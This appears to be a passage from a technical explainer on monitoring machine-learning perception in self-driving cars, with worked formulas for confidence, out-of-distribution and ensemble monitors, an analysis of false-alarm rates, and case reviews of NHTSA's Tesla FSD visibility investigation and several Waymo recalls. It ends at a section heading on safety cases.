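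Engineers prefer simple monitors because a simple component is easier to make reliable, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, explain in their review of the field. On a factory robot, a monitor can compare the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser scanner reports with the braking distance:

braking distance = v² ÷ (2a)

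Here v is the speed and a the deceleration. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. This braking test involves no machine learning, but on a street it would stop the car for anything the laser hits, including the confetti. Ferreira and colleagues consider that too conservative. A road vehicle therefore also needs a monitor that checks the learned detector's output, which is much harder to do.

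### Confident and wrong

The easiest quantity to check is the confidence score that a network already computes. A classifier gives each of its k classes a raw score s and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in class j = e^(s_j) ÷ [e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_k)]

Suppose the raw scores for the part of the picture where the woman is walking behind the confetti are 1 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 8 for background. The confidence in background is then 99.7%. The formula only compares the classes, so confidence is high whenever one raw score is far above the others, even if the picture resembles nothing in the training data.

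Low confidence reveals some ordinary borderline cases, such as a half-hidden cyclist. But Ferreira and colleagues warn against using unadjusted confidence scores to detect failures, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. In one example, a dog crosses the road in front of a car whose network was trained on the Cityscapes collection of street scenes. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so any class the network assigns to the dog is wrong.

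Missed objects are also a problem for the monitor, because a detector scores only the objects it reports. It did not report the woman, so there is no low score to raise an alarm, and the monitor has to rely on other evidence.

### Picture quality and distance from the training data

Some monitors examine the picture before the detector processes it. Average brightness reveals darkness, and the share of pixels at the maximum value reveals glare. A common check for blur compares each pixel with its surroundings:

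sharpness = average over all pixels of (pixel value − average of its four neighbours)²

Fog, a dirty lens and poor focus all lower an image's measured sharpness. So does an empty road covered in snow, even when nothing is wrong with the camera. Confetti in sharp focus raises it, because every piece adds edges. Quality checks also miss faint disturbances. In an example from Hu and colleagues, noise rated as invisible to people changed a detector's output.

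*Out-of-distribution detection* measures how far a new input lies from the training data. One common method records k values of the network's internal activity for every training picture and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each value. For a new picture with activity z₁ to z_k, the monitor computes

distance² = [(z₁ − μ₁) ÷ σ₁]² + … + [(z_k − μ_k) ÷ σ_k]²

and raises an alarm above a threshold. The widely used *Mahalanobis distance* also corrects for values that tend to rise and fall together. This kind of monitor can respond to conditions that nobody has named, since it needs examples only of normal pictures.

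Monitoring a network's activity across the whole picture can still miss a small disturbance that obscures a pedestrian. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall and 40 wide fills about 0.2% of a 1,920 × 1,080 picture, so a small cloud of paper directly in front of her may barely change the overall activity. The activity also depends on what was useful in training, so a network that never needed to distinguish confetti from foliage may respond to both in the same way.

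Ferreira and colleagues also point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. A detector may find every pedestrian in an unfamiliar city but miss one on an ordinary street at noon. They therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs, while still testing them on every kind of unfamiliar input that a safety analysis identifies.

### Comparing several answers

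Another family of monitors compares answers that ought to agree. If K networks give the same object the confidence scores p₁ to p_K, with average p̄, their disagreement is

variance = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_K − p̄)²] ÷ K

Scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 give a variance of 0.11, which is high for numbers between 0 and 1. Random differences in training tend to produce such disagreement when the recordings contain little guidance. But if all four networks learned from recordings without confetti, they may all miss the woman, and the variance will be close to zero. Running four networks also takes about four times as much computing. And the threshold may not suit other weather. In Patel and Jung's experiment, a threshold chosen in clear conditions let through nearly twice the share of errors in rain.

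Sensors of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. A monitor can count the laser points in the car's path that don't belong to any object the camera-based detector reported. If the LiDAR returns 60 points from the woman's legs and the camera-based detector reports no object there, something is wrong. But the count doesn't show which sensor is right, because the paper also reflects laser light. Spray from a truck can degrade both sensors at once, as the measurements at the start showed. A car that has only cameras can compare overlapping views, but low sun may blind several cameras at once.

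A monitor can also compare each moment with the one before:

expected position = last position + speed × elapsed time

A car 40 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 5 m/s, should be 39.5 metres away a tenth of a second later. If it vanishes from the detector's list and nothing has moved in front of it, the monitor can raise an alarm. This check catches flickering detections, like the parked cars that disappeared and reappeared in the Volkswagen test. It can't catch an object the detector never found, because there is no earlier position to predict from.

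### A monitor with readable rules

Most of these monitors output a number with no explanation. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built one whose rules people can read. They ran the detector YOLOv5 on road pictures from the BDD100K collection and recorded whether it missed an object in each. They described each picture's conditions with eight attributes: weather, type of road scene, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, and whether the picture was blurred or low in contrast.

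An algorithm then sorted the pictures into groups, each around a typical example called a prototype. Membership in a group is *fuzzy*, meaning a matter of degree. For conditions o and a prototype p, it is

membership = 1 ÷ [1 + (distance between o and p)² ÷ σ²]

where σ is the spread of the group. Conditions identical to the prototype have a membership of 1, those at a distance of σ have 0.5 and those at 3σ have 0.1. Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, expect the detector to be reliable", or unreliable. The algorithm learns from one picture at a time, so engineers can continue its training after they change the detector.

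The analysis sorted 6,127 pictures into ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One group showed dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights, and the other showed city streets on overcast days with particular values of brightness, contrast and clearness. Engineers can list such conditions as exclusions in the description of the operational design domain, which they can't do with a Mahalanobis distance.

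Salvi and colleagues then compared the rules with four other monitors: two simple statistical classifiers, a neural network, and one that raised alarms at random. They used further pictures from the same collection, showing only conditions within the new ODD. The table gives percentages of all the pictures. A "hazardous miss" is a missed object in the area directly ahead, which could lead to a collision with a stopped car.

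| Monitor | Any miss: caught | Any miss: let through | Any miss: needless alarms | Hazardous miss: caught | Hazardous miss: let through | Hazardous miss: needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.5 | 29.0 | 20.8 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
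| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy rules increased safety more than the other monitors did, without loss of availability. Their results support only the claim about availability. The fuzzy rules raised the fewest needless alarms, but they caught about 4% of the pictures with a missed object and none of the hazardous misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have done equally well on the hazardous misses and raised no needless alarms. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain in safety to having already excluded the unreliable conditions, which left little to improve. But the detector still missed at least one object in roughly 40% of the remaining pictures.

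The alternatives were no better in practice. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but raised needless alarms on more than three-quarters of the pictures. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the two statistical classifiers were about as good as random alarms at catching errors. This result partly confirms an earlier finding about monitors that check a network's input.

None of these rankings is firm, because the percentages for hazardous misses correspond to only about a dozen pictures. For each monitor, "caught" and "let through" should also add up to the detector's error rate, which is the same for all of them. For misses of any kind, however, the totals range from 40% to 47%, which suggests that the scores don't all come from the same set of pictures. The comparison scores pictures one at a time, so it can't show whether an alarm would have come early enough.

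None of the eight attributes describes objects in the air, such as confetti. A festival on a sunny afternoon would count as a clear day on a city street, and the rules would raise an alarm only if the confetti shifted the brightness, contrast or clearness towards one of the two unreliable groups.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can be right about almost every frame and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is degraded, and the monitor raises an alarm on 95% of the degraded frames and 1% of the normal ones. A million frames then include 100 degraded ones, which produce 95 correct alarms, and 999,900 normal ones, which produce 9,999 false alarms:

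share of alarms that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

At ten frames per second, the car would have a false alarm about every ten seconds. Catching all 100 degraded frames would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 0.99%. To make half the alarms correct, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to about one in every 10,500 normal frames. Under the zero-failure bound, they would need more than 31,000 independent normal test samples without a false alarm to show this with 95% confidence.

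Combining several frames can help a great deal. Suppose the monitor alerts the car only when at least three of the last five frames look degraded. If false alarms strike frames independently, the probability that a normal stretch sets it off is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

The rule catches 99.9% of stretches in which all five frames are degraded. About 91% of the alarms are now right, excluding the moments when a disturbance begins or ends. The delay is small because the third degraded frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and the car travels less than 3 metres in that time.

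But false alarms are rarely independent. If a snow-covered field looks like fog to a contrast check, it will probably keep looking like fog until it is out of view, like the wet hedge described earlier. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come in such long runs. The rule removes nearly all the others but none of these, so 0.1% of frames still cause false alarms, and only about 9% of the alarms are correct. Averaging can't correct a persistent mistake, and a software bug can cause one. *Tesla Full Self-Driving bug falsely flags dirty cameras, demands service* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a software update was flagging clean cameras and telling owners to book a service appointment. Tesla confirmed the bug and began cancelling the appointments.

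Longer averages suppress more noise but take longer to respond. Averaging a score over w independent frames divides its random variation by √w, so halving the variation takes four times as many frames. If the threshold lies halfway between the normal and degraded levels, a two-second average responds to a sudden change after about one second, when half the confetti would already have blown past. A car travelling at 50 km/h with the woman 28 metres ahead needs 14 metres to brake and covers the other 14 in about a second. The averaging alone would use up that second and leave no time for the computer and the brakes to respond.

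### Slowing, stopping and handing over

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does in response. Let P be the share of alarms that are right, B the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is right, and C the harm it causes when the alarm is false. Responding is worthwhile if

P × B > (1 − P) × C

When 0.94% of alarms are correct, B must be more than 105 times C. Easing off the accelerator on an empty road may well meet this condition, but an emergency stop in dense traffic probably doesn't. It therefore makes sense to use a sensitive threshold for mild responses, and a stricter threshold or agreement between several monitors for severe ones.

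Slowing down gives the sensors more time and makes a collision less violent, because halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter. But gentle braking from 50 to 25 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 24 metres, so it does little to help someone 28 metres ahead. Braking can also lead to a rear-end collision, even when the alarm is correct.

Stopping keeps a car from running into anyone, but other vehicles can still hit it. Fog on a motorway impairs the view of the drivers behind as well as the car's cameras. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so outsiders can't tell whether a monitor contributed to either one. The crashes still show how dangerous it can be to stop in a traffic lane. Driving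 on to a hard shoulder or an exit is often safer, but the car must then rely for longer on perception that has just become doubtful.

Handing over to a driver works only if the driver is ready. A driver who needs four seconds to look up, understand the scene and react will travel 56 metres in that time at 50 km/h, twice the distance to the woman. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes *automation complacency*, people's tendency to pay less attention when a system usually works. In its main example, from 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Tesla's driver assistance on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

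The right response also depends on the cause, which may not be clear from the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor can help when noise has degraded the first one. It doesn't help when a detector trained in summer fails to recognise people in winter clothes, because the sensor data are fine. When an object belongs to no class the network was trained on, they advise against any response that depends on getting a better classification from the network. Slowing down and handing over control don't require one.

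### The investigation of Tesla's warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla's "degradation detection system" is meant to recognise when the cameras can't provide a reliable view and to warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating it since 2024.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA wanted to know how FSD responded to such conditions, whether there had been similar crashes and what Tesla had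 changed.

On 18 March 2026, the agency closed this evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, and the number of deaths was still one. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* puts the new total at 3,203,754 vehicles, and *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* lists models built up to 2026. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), citing Reuters at second hand, reports that NHTSA was examining six more incidents.

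The closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check for consistency over time might have revealed that FSD had lost track of a vehicle, but not that it had failed to detect one in the first place.

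Tesla developed the monitor when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. A car without radar or LiDAR can't check its cameras' data against a different kind of sensor. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued at the time that the cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that people also drive with their eyes. Jalopnik replies that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar. That is a strong argument for radar as a second source in these conditions, although radar has its own weaknesses, such as ghost targets.

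The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the crash to the agency. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars. Even if the technique works as Tesla says, it would not obviously help with fog and dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

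The nine crashes don't show how often the monitor fails, because when it warned a driver in time, there was usually no crash to report. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what an assessor would need. Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long the alert takes to follow and how long the driver then has before FSD disengages. For two versions of its "Vision Failsafe", Tesla must also supply the alarm thresholds, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. These questions suggest that Vision Failsafe is itself a learned classifier.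 If so, like the detector, it may fail on disturbances absent from its training data.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about false alarms, including which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and whether those updates made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Drivers learn to ignore an alert that sounds too often, which could justify a quieter one, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may not notice a silent yellow message.

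NHTSA's inquiry covers Tesla's public statements because they affect how closely drivers watch the road. Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But Musk replied to a comment that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla has also claimed that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". NHTSA asks whether these statements are accurate, and notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

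Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. As of early December, no reply appears to be public and there is no sign of a recall or an end to the investigation, so the defect remains an allegation. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather and announces less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. The looser monitoring makes it more important that a warning reaches the driver in time.

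Glare, fog and dust can all be named in advance, and any of the lists described earlier would include most of them. Tesla could have collected examples of each, tested its monitor on them and measured how early the warning came. NHTSA defines reduced visibility more broadly, covering any airborne obstruction that the vehicle can't clear and that prevents it from classifying objects properly, which would include confetti. In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions its system cannot recognise, and Tesla could answer for confetti only if somebody had thought of testing it.

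## Finding and repairing failures after release

Some failures appear only after customers have started using the cars, so ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to monitor its vehicles in the field, evaluate what it finds, and resolve any issue that makes the risk unreasonable. Three recalls by Waymo show how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked.

### Observing, evaluating and resolving

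Once the system is in operation, the manufacturer looks for hazards, insufficiencies and triggering conditions that it had not identified before. It also checks whether its earlier assumptions still hold.

Some problems show up only as a rise in numbers. Suppose a fleet normally records five events of a certain kind per month and then records twelve. If the events are independent and nothing has changed, the probability of twelve or more is

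1 − e⁻⁵ × (5⁰/0! + 5¹/1! + … + 5¹¹/11!) ≈ 0.5%

so something probably has changed. But a team that tracks 200 such kinds of event will see about one rise like this every month by chance, and engineers have to look at the recordings to tell the difference.

The team then evaluates whether the risk still meets the acceptance criterion. It often has to decide before it knows how frequent the problem is, because the rate after a single event is as uncertain as it was in the earlier dust example. If the risk may be unreasonable, the manufacturer can restrict the function immediately and develop a lasting repair later. Because the repair changes the system, the team has to repeat the affected analyses and tests.

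In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to NHTSA in a Part 573 report, so Waymo's reports are its own account of what went wrong. Waymo owns all its cars and can change the software or operating limits of the whole fleet without waiting for anyone to visit a workshop. A company that sells cars to the public has less control over when a repair takes effect.

### Flooded roads

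On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek.

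Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy made cars less likely to reach a flood, but Waymo described no change in how they would behave if they did. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that the company was working on additional software safeguards.

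A month after the San Antonio incident, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta. Videos showed at least one Waymo stalled with water close to its headlights, and a car carrying a local journalist tried several times to get through flooded streets before leaving her stranded. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. On 18 November it paused service in San Francisco too. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. According to The Machine Record's incident tracker, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo had followed the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere.

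These later incidents don't prove that the interim remedy failed at its stated purpose. Waymo had defined the defect as occurring on "higher speed roadways", and the reports don't give the speed limits of the streets in Atlanta and San Francisco. If those streets had lower limits, the recall described the condition too narrowly. Stopping at the edge of the water and blocking a junction is also a different error from driving into the water.

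In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. As of early December, no such report appears to be public. Waymo may have improved the software in the meantime, but outsiders have no description of a final repair to assess.

### Freeway construction zones

The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles and two groups of incidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which its cars didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of and responded to closures.

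On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Waymo attributes this to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures had not prevented these events. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

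In the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, Waymo promised only unspecified software improvements and additional procedures. The amended version of 2 July is more useful to an assessor because it describes the changes. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also let remote staff help more when a car had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the driverless fleet by 29 June.

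The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November and another tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department points out in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the latest incidents happened despite the earlier restriction and the corrective actions after May. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

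On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from a small motoring site, reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo was still working on the remedy.

The June repair evidently did not eliminate the failure. It may still have reduced the number of incidents per freeway mile, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate that rate before and after the repair. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that the company expanded its Californian service area in August, which probably brought its cars past more roadworks. The new incidents may also have a different cause. Waymo cites "unusual circumstances" in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual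 traffic control*, but the article doesn't explain them.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and made the car move off.

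Neither part was obviously faulty. Clearing the way for a bus makes sense, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. A test that ended once the car had stopped would also have missed the error, because the car moved off afterwards.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a correction outside its normal schedule and installed it in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and knew of no collisions. The recall, decided on 2 December, covered 3,067 vehicles.

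KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, as saying that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". But the school district in Austin reported a 20th citation by 1 December, which a spokesperson stressed was after the fix. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district had asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were getting on and off buses, and the company refused.

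In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy was inadequate.

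The fact that most incidents came later doesn't settle the matter, because the later period was much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the nine school months after it:

before: 20 ÷ 2 = 10 per month

after: 30 ÷ 9 ≈ 3.3 per month

If 60% of the incidents came after the fix but the monthly rate fell by two-thirds, the fix would have helped, but cars would still have been passing stopped buses.

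Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to pursue it, so cars could have passed buses without receiving one. The eight months without a citation also include the summer holidays, which leave about five months of school. That would still be good evidence of an improvement if citations reliably reflected violations, since at a true rate of one citation per school month, the probability of none in five months would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

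Waymo may also have repaired only one of several causes. Its engineers had been investigating an increase in how often its cars passed buses, which suggests that some cars already did so before the August release. Removing the error introduced by that release would return the rate to its earlier level, and only the other changes in the update could reduce it further.

### What failed in each case

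Deep water, a closed lane and an extended stop arm all change what the car should do, so none of them is noise in the sense used here. The failures also arose at different points between the sensors and the brakes.

Another recall involved a failure more like the confetti scene. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove forward into a collision. The right action was still to wait, even though the evidence for it was temporarily hidden. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November. The table gives the time from the first event in Waymo's account to the end of the update.

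| Condition | What the car had recognised | What went wrong | Time to complete the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Water that might be too deep | It slowed down but did not stop | No final remedy public |
| Closed ramp in Phoenix | Not the closure signs | It drove past them into the roadworks | 79 days |
| Closed lane in the Bay Area | Unclear from Waymo's account | It gave other hazards priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both | 42 days |
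| School bus | Apparently the bus, since it had stopped or was stopping | It decided that it was in the way | 56 days |
| Police officer | The officer, until traffic hid the view | It drove on when the junction looked clear | 182 days |

Only the Phoenix incidents were clearly failures of recognition. The car in San Antonio had already detected the water, so a better water detector would not by itself have kept it out of the flood. A manufacturer that sends every incident to the perception team will therefore sometimes retrain a component that worked.

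The recalls also show that conditions found only in use can be narrower versions of ones already on a test list. Almost any list would include flooding, roadworks and school buses, but the failures involved water on a faster road, cones next to some other hazard, and a bus that stood still while new software predicted its next move. A team could have tested "school bus" many times and correctly recorded a pass before the August release made an ordinary encounter hazardous, although nothing on the street had changed.

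Even after 170 million driverless miles, a figure given by the Los Angeles Times, Waymo was still discovering how its cars behaved around floods and roadworks. This is to be expected when many different conditions are each rare.

### Four kinds of repair

*Retraining* suits a detector that fails to recognise something. Engineers collect examples of the condition, label them and train the network again. Retraining can fail because the network learns the recorded examples too narrowly, as in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment. It can also make the network worse at other tasks, such as recognising cyclists, because training may adjust any of its parameters. Waymo reports better recognition of construction zones but doesn't say whether it retrained a network to achieve this.

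*Adding a rule* suits a wrong decision. A rule such as "never move off while the stop arm is extended" is easy to read and to test, but it depends on recognising the stop arm. It can also conflict with other rules, as the feature for clearing the way did. And it needs a threshold whenever the condition is a matter of degree. Suppose a car can safely cross water up to 20 cm deep and estimates the depth with a standard error of 5 cm. To stop in 95% of the cases where the water is exactly 20 cm deep, it has to stop whenever the estimate exceeds

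20 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 11.8 cm

At this threshold, it will also stop for about 36% of harmless puddles 10 cm deep. These numbers are invented, but this kind of error does happen. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* describes a Waymo that blocked traffic in early May in front of water that human drivers crossed without trouble. It is unknown whether this was related to the recall.

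*Restricting the ODD* is the fastest repair. Waymo did it within a day of the San Antonio flood, and it doesn't require a full understanding of the failure. But the operator has to know where and when the condition will occur. A map can include planned roadworks, but not a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago. Similarly, the operator could avoid confetti at announced parades, but not at a wedding. If forecasts miss one flood in ten, the cars will encounter that flood with the old software. A car already on the road when the rain starts also needs a safe way to leave the restricted area.

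A wider restriction also has greater drawbacks. Keeping all cars off freeways prevents them from entering freeway construction zones, but it makes many journeys longer and moves the driving to streets with more pedestrians and cyclists.

*Remote help* means that a car requests instructions from a person in a control centre. It suits slow, puzzling situations such as a blocked street, but only if the car detects that it needs help, which it won't if it fails to detect the roadworks. A person also can't respond in time when a pedestrian appears 28 metres ahead.

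Requests can also arrive all at once. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once in ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. On average, that keeps

3,000 ÷ 10 × 2/60 = 10 people

busy, so a staff of 20 seems generous. If a storm makes 200 cars ask at the same moment, the last of them wait 18 minutes for an answer, possibly in the middle of a junction. Such shared causes do occur. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) recalls a power cut in San Francisco that left Waymo's cars standing in the streets, and at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopping abruptly in a Chinese city.

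The four repairs fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. After May, Waymo changed recognition, priorities, speed, route information and remote help together. But an outsider can't tell which changes worked, or which one the cars in November still lacked.

### Testing a repair

Engineers usually begin by replaying the recorded incident with the new software. If the detector still misses the woman behind the confetti, the repair has failed, but finding her shows only that the repair works on this one recording. The replay also becomes unrealistic once the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, because the recorded pictures no longer match the car's position. To test what happens after that point, the team needs a simulator or a test track.

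Next, the team has to vary the incident. For the confetti, it could change the size, colour and density of the pieces, the duration of the cloud, the pedestrian's coat and the light. The team should hide some variants from the engineers who make the repair. If they train the system on paper confetti, the hidden set might contain leaves, foil and packaging. Success on the hidden set suggests that the repair works for solid pieces in the air. If the repair works only on paper, the team should limit its claim to paper and keep the other materials on its list of open problems.

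The tests also need cases in which the car should not react. A detector trained on confetti may start to report pedestrians in clouds of confetti that contain no one, and a car with a new flood rule may stop for puddles. The most informative cases for a decision rule lie just above and just below its threshold. The school bus test has to include other priority vehicles nearby and run until the bus has switched off its lights and folded in its stop arm.

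To look for damage elsewhere, the team runs the old and new versions on the same large set of ordinary scenes and compares them scene by scene. Suppose 10,000 independent scenes give this result:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 9,785 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 |

The number of failures falls from 200 to 155, because the new version handles 60 scenes in which the old one failed and fails in 15 that the old one handled. If the two versions were equally good, these 75 scenes would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million comparisons. So the new version is better on average. But somebody has to look at each of the 15 new failures, and if 12 of them show pedestrians at dusk, the team should reject the repair despite the better total.

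After these tests, the manufacturer can install the repair in a few cars first and extend it gradually, as Waymo did with its school-bus correction. It then has to count how often the repaired cars meet the condition as well as how often they fail. Suppose the old software passed one stopped bus in 200, and the company wants to show that the repair has removed at least 90% of these failures. The new rate must then be below one in 2,000. By the zero-failure bound, this requires

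n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 5,990

independent encounters without a failure. A fleet that meets 300 stopped buses on a school day would need 20 school days. Peña's statement about outperforming human drivers, which KSAT published 23 days after the fix was complete, came without any count of encounters. With such a count for the months before and after the fix, NHTSA could calculate both rates directly.

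This kind of confirmation is impractical for rare conditions. At the hypothetical frequency given earlier, a fleet driving a million hours a month would encounter confetti with a pedestrian in a car's path for only about one of those hours, perhaps mostly at the same few parades. The manufacturer would have to rely mainly on staged tests and keep watching for confetti clouds that differ from the ones it staged.

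## Arguing that the component is safe enough, and judging the argument

A manufacturer has to combine its incomplete evidence from lists, tests, searches and driving into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) divides a safety case into claims about safety, evidence such as analyses and test results, and the argument that connects them. Engineers split each claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each of them.

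Test results alone do not make a safety case. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, proposes that manufacturers also explain to the regulator why their evidence is complete enough to support their claims. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* offers patterns for such arguments, which a team can adapt to its own vehicle.

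### A short argument for one detector

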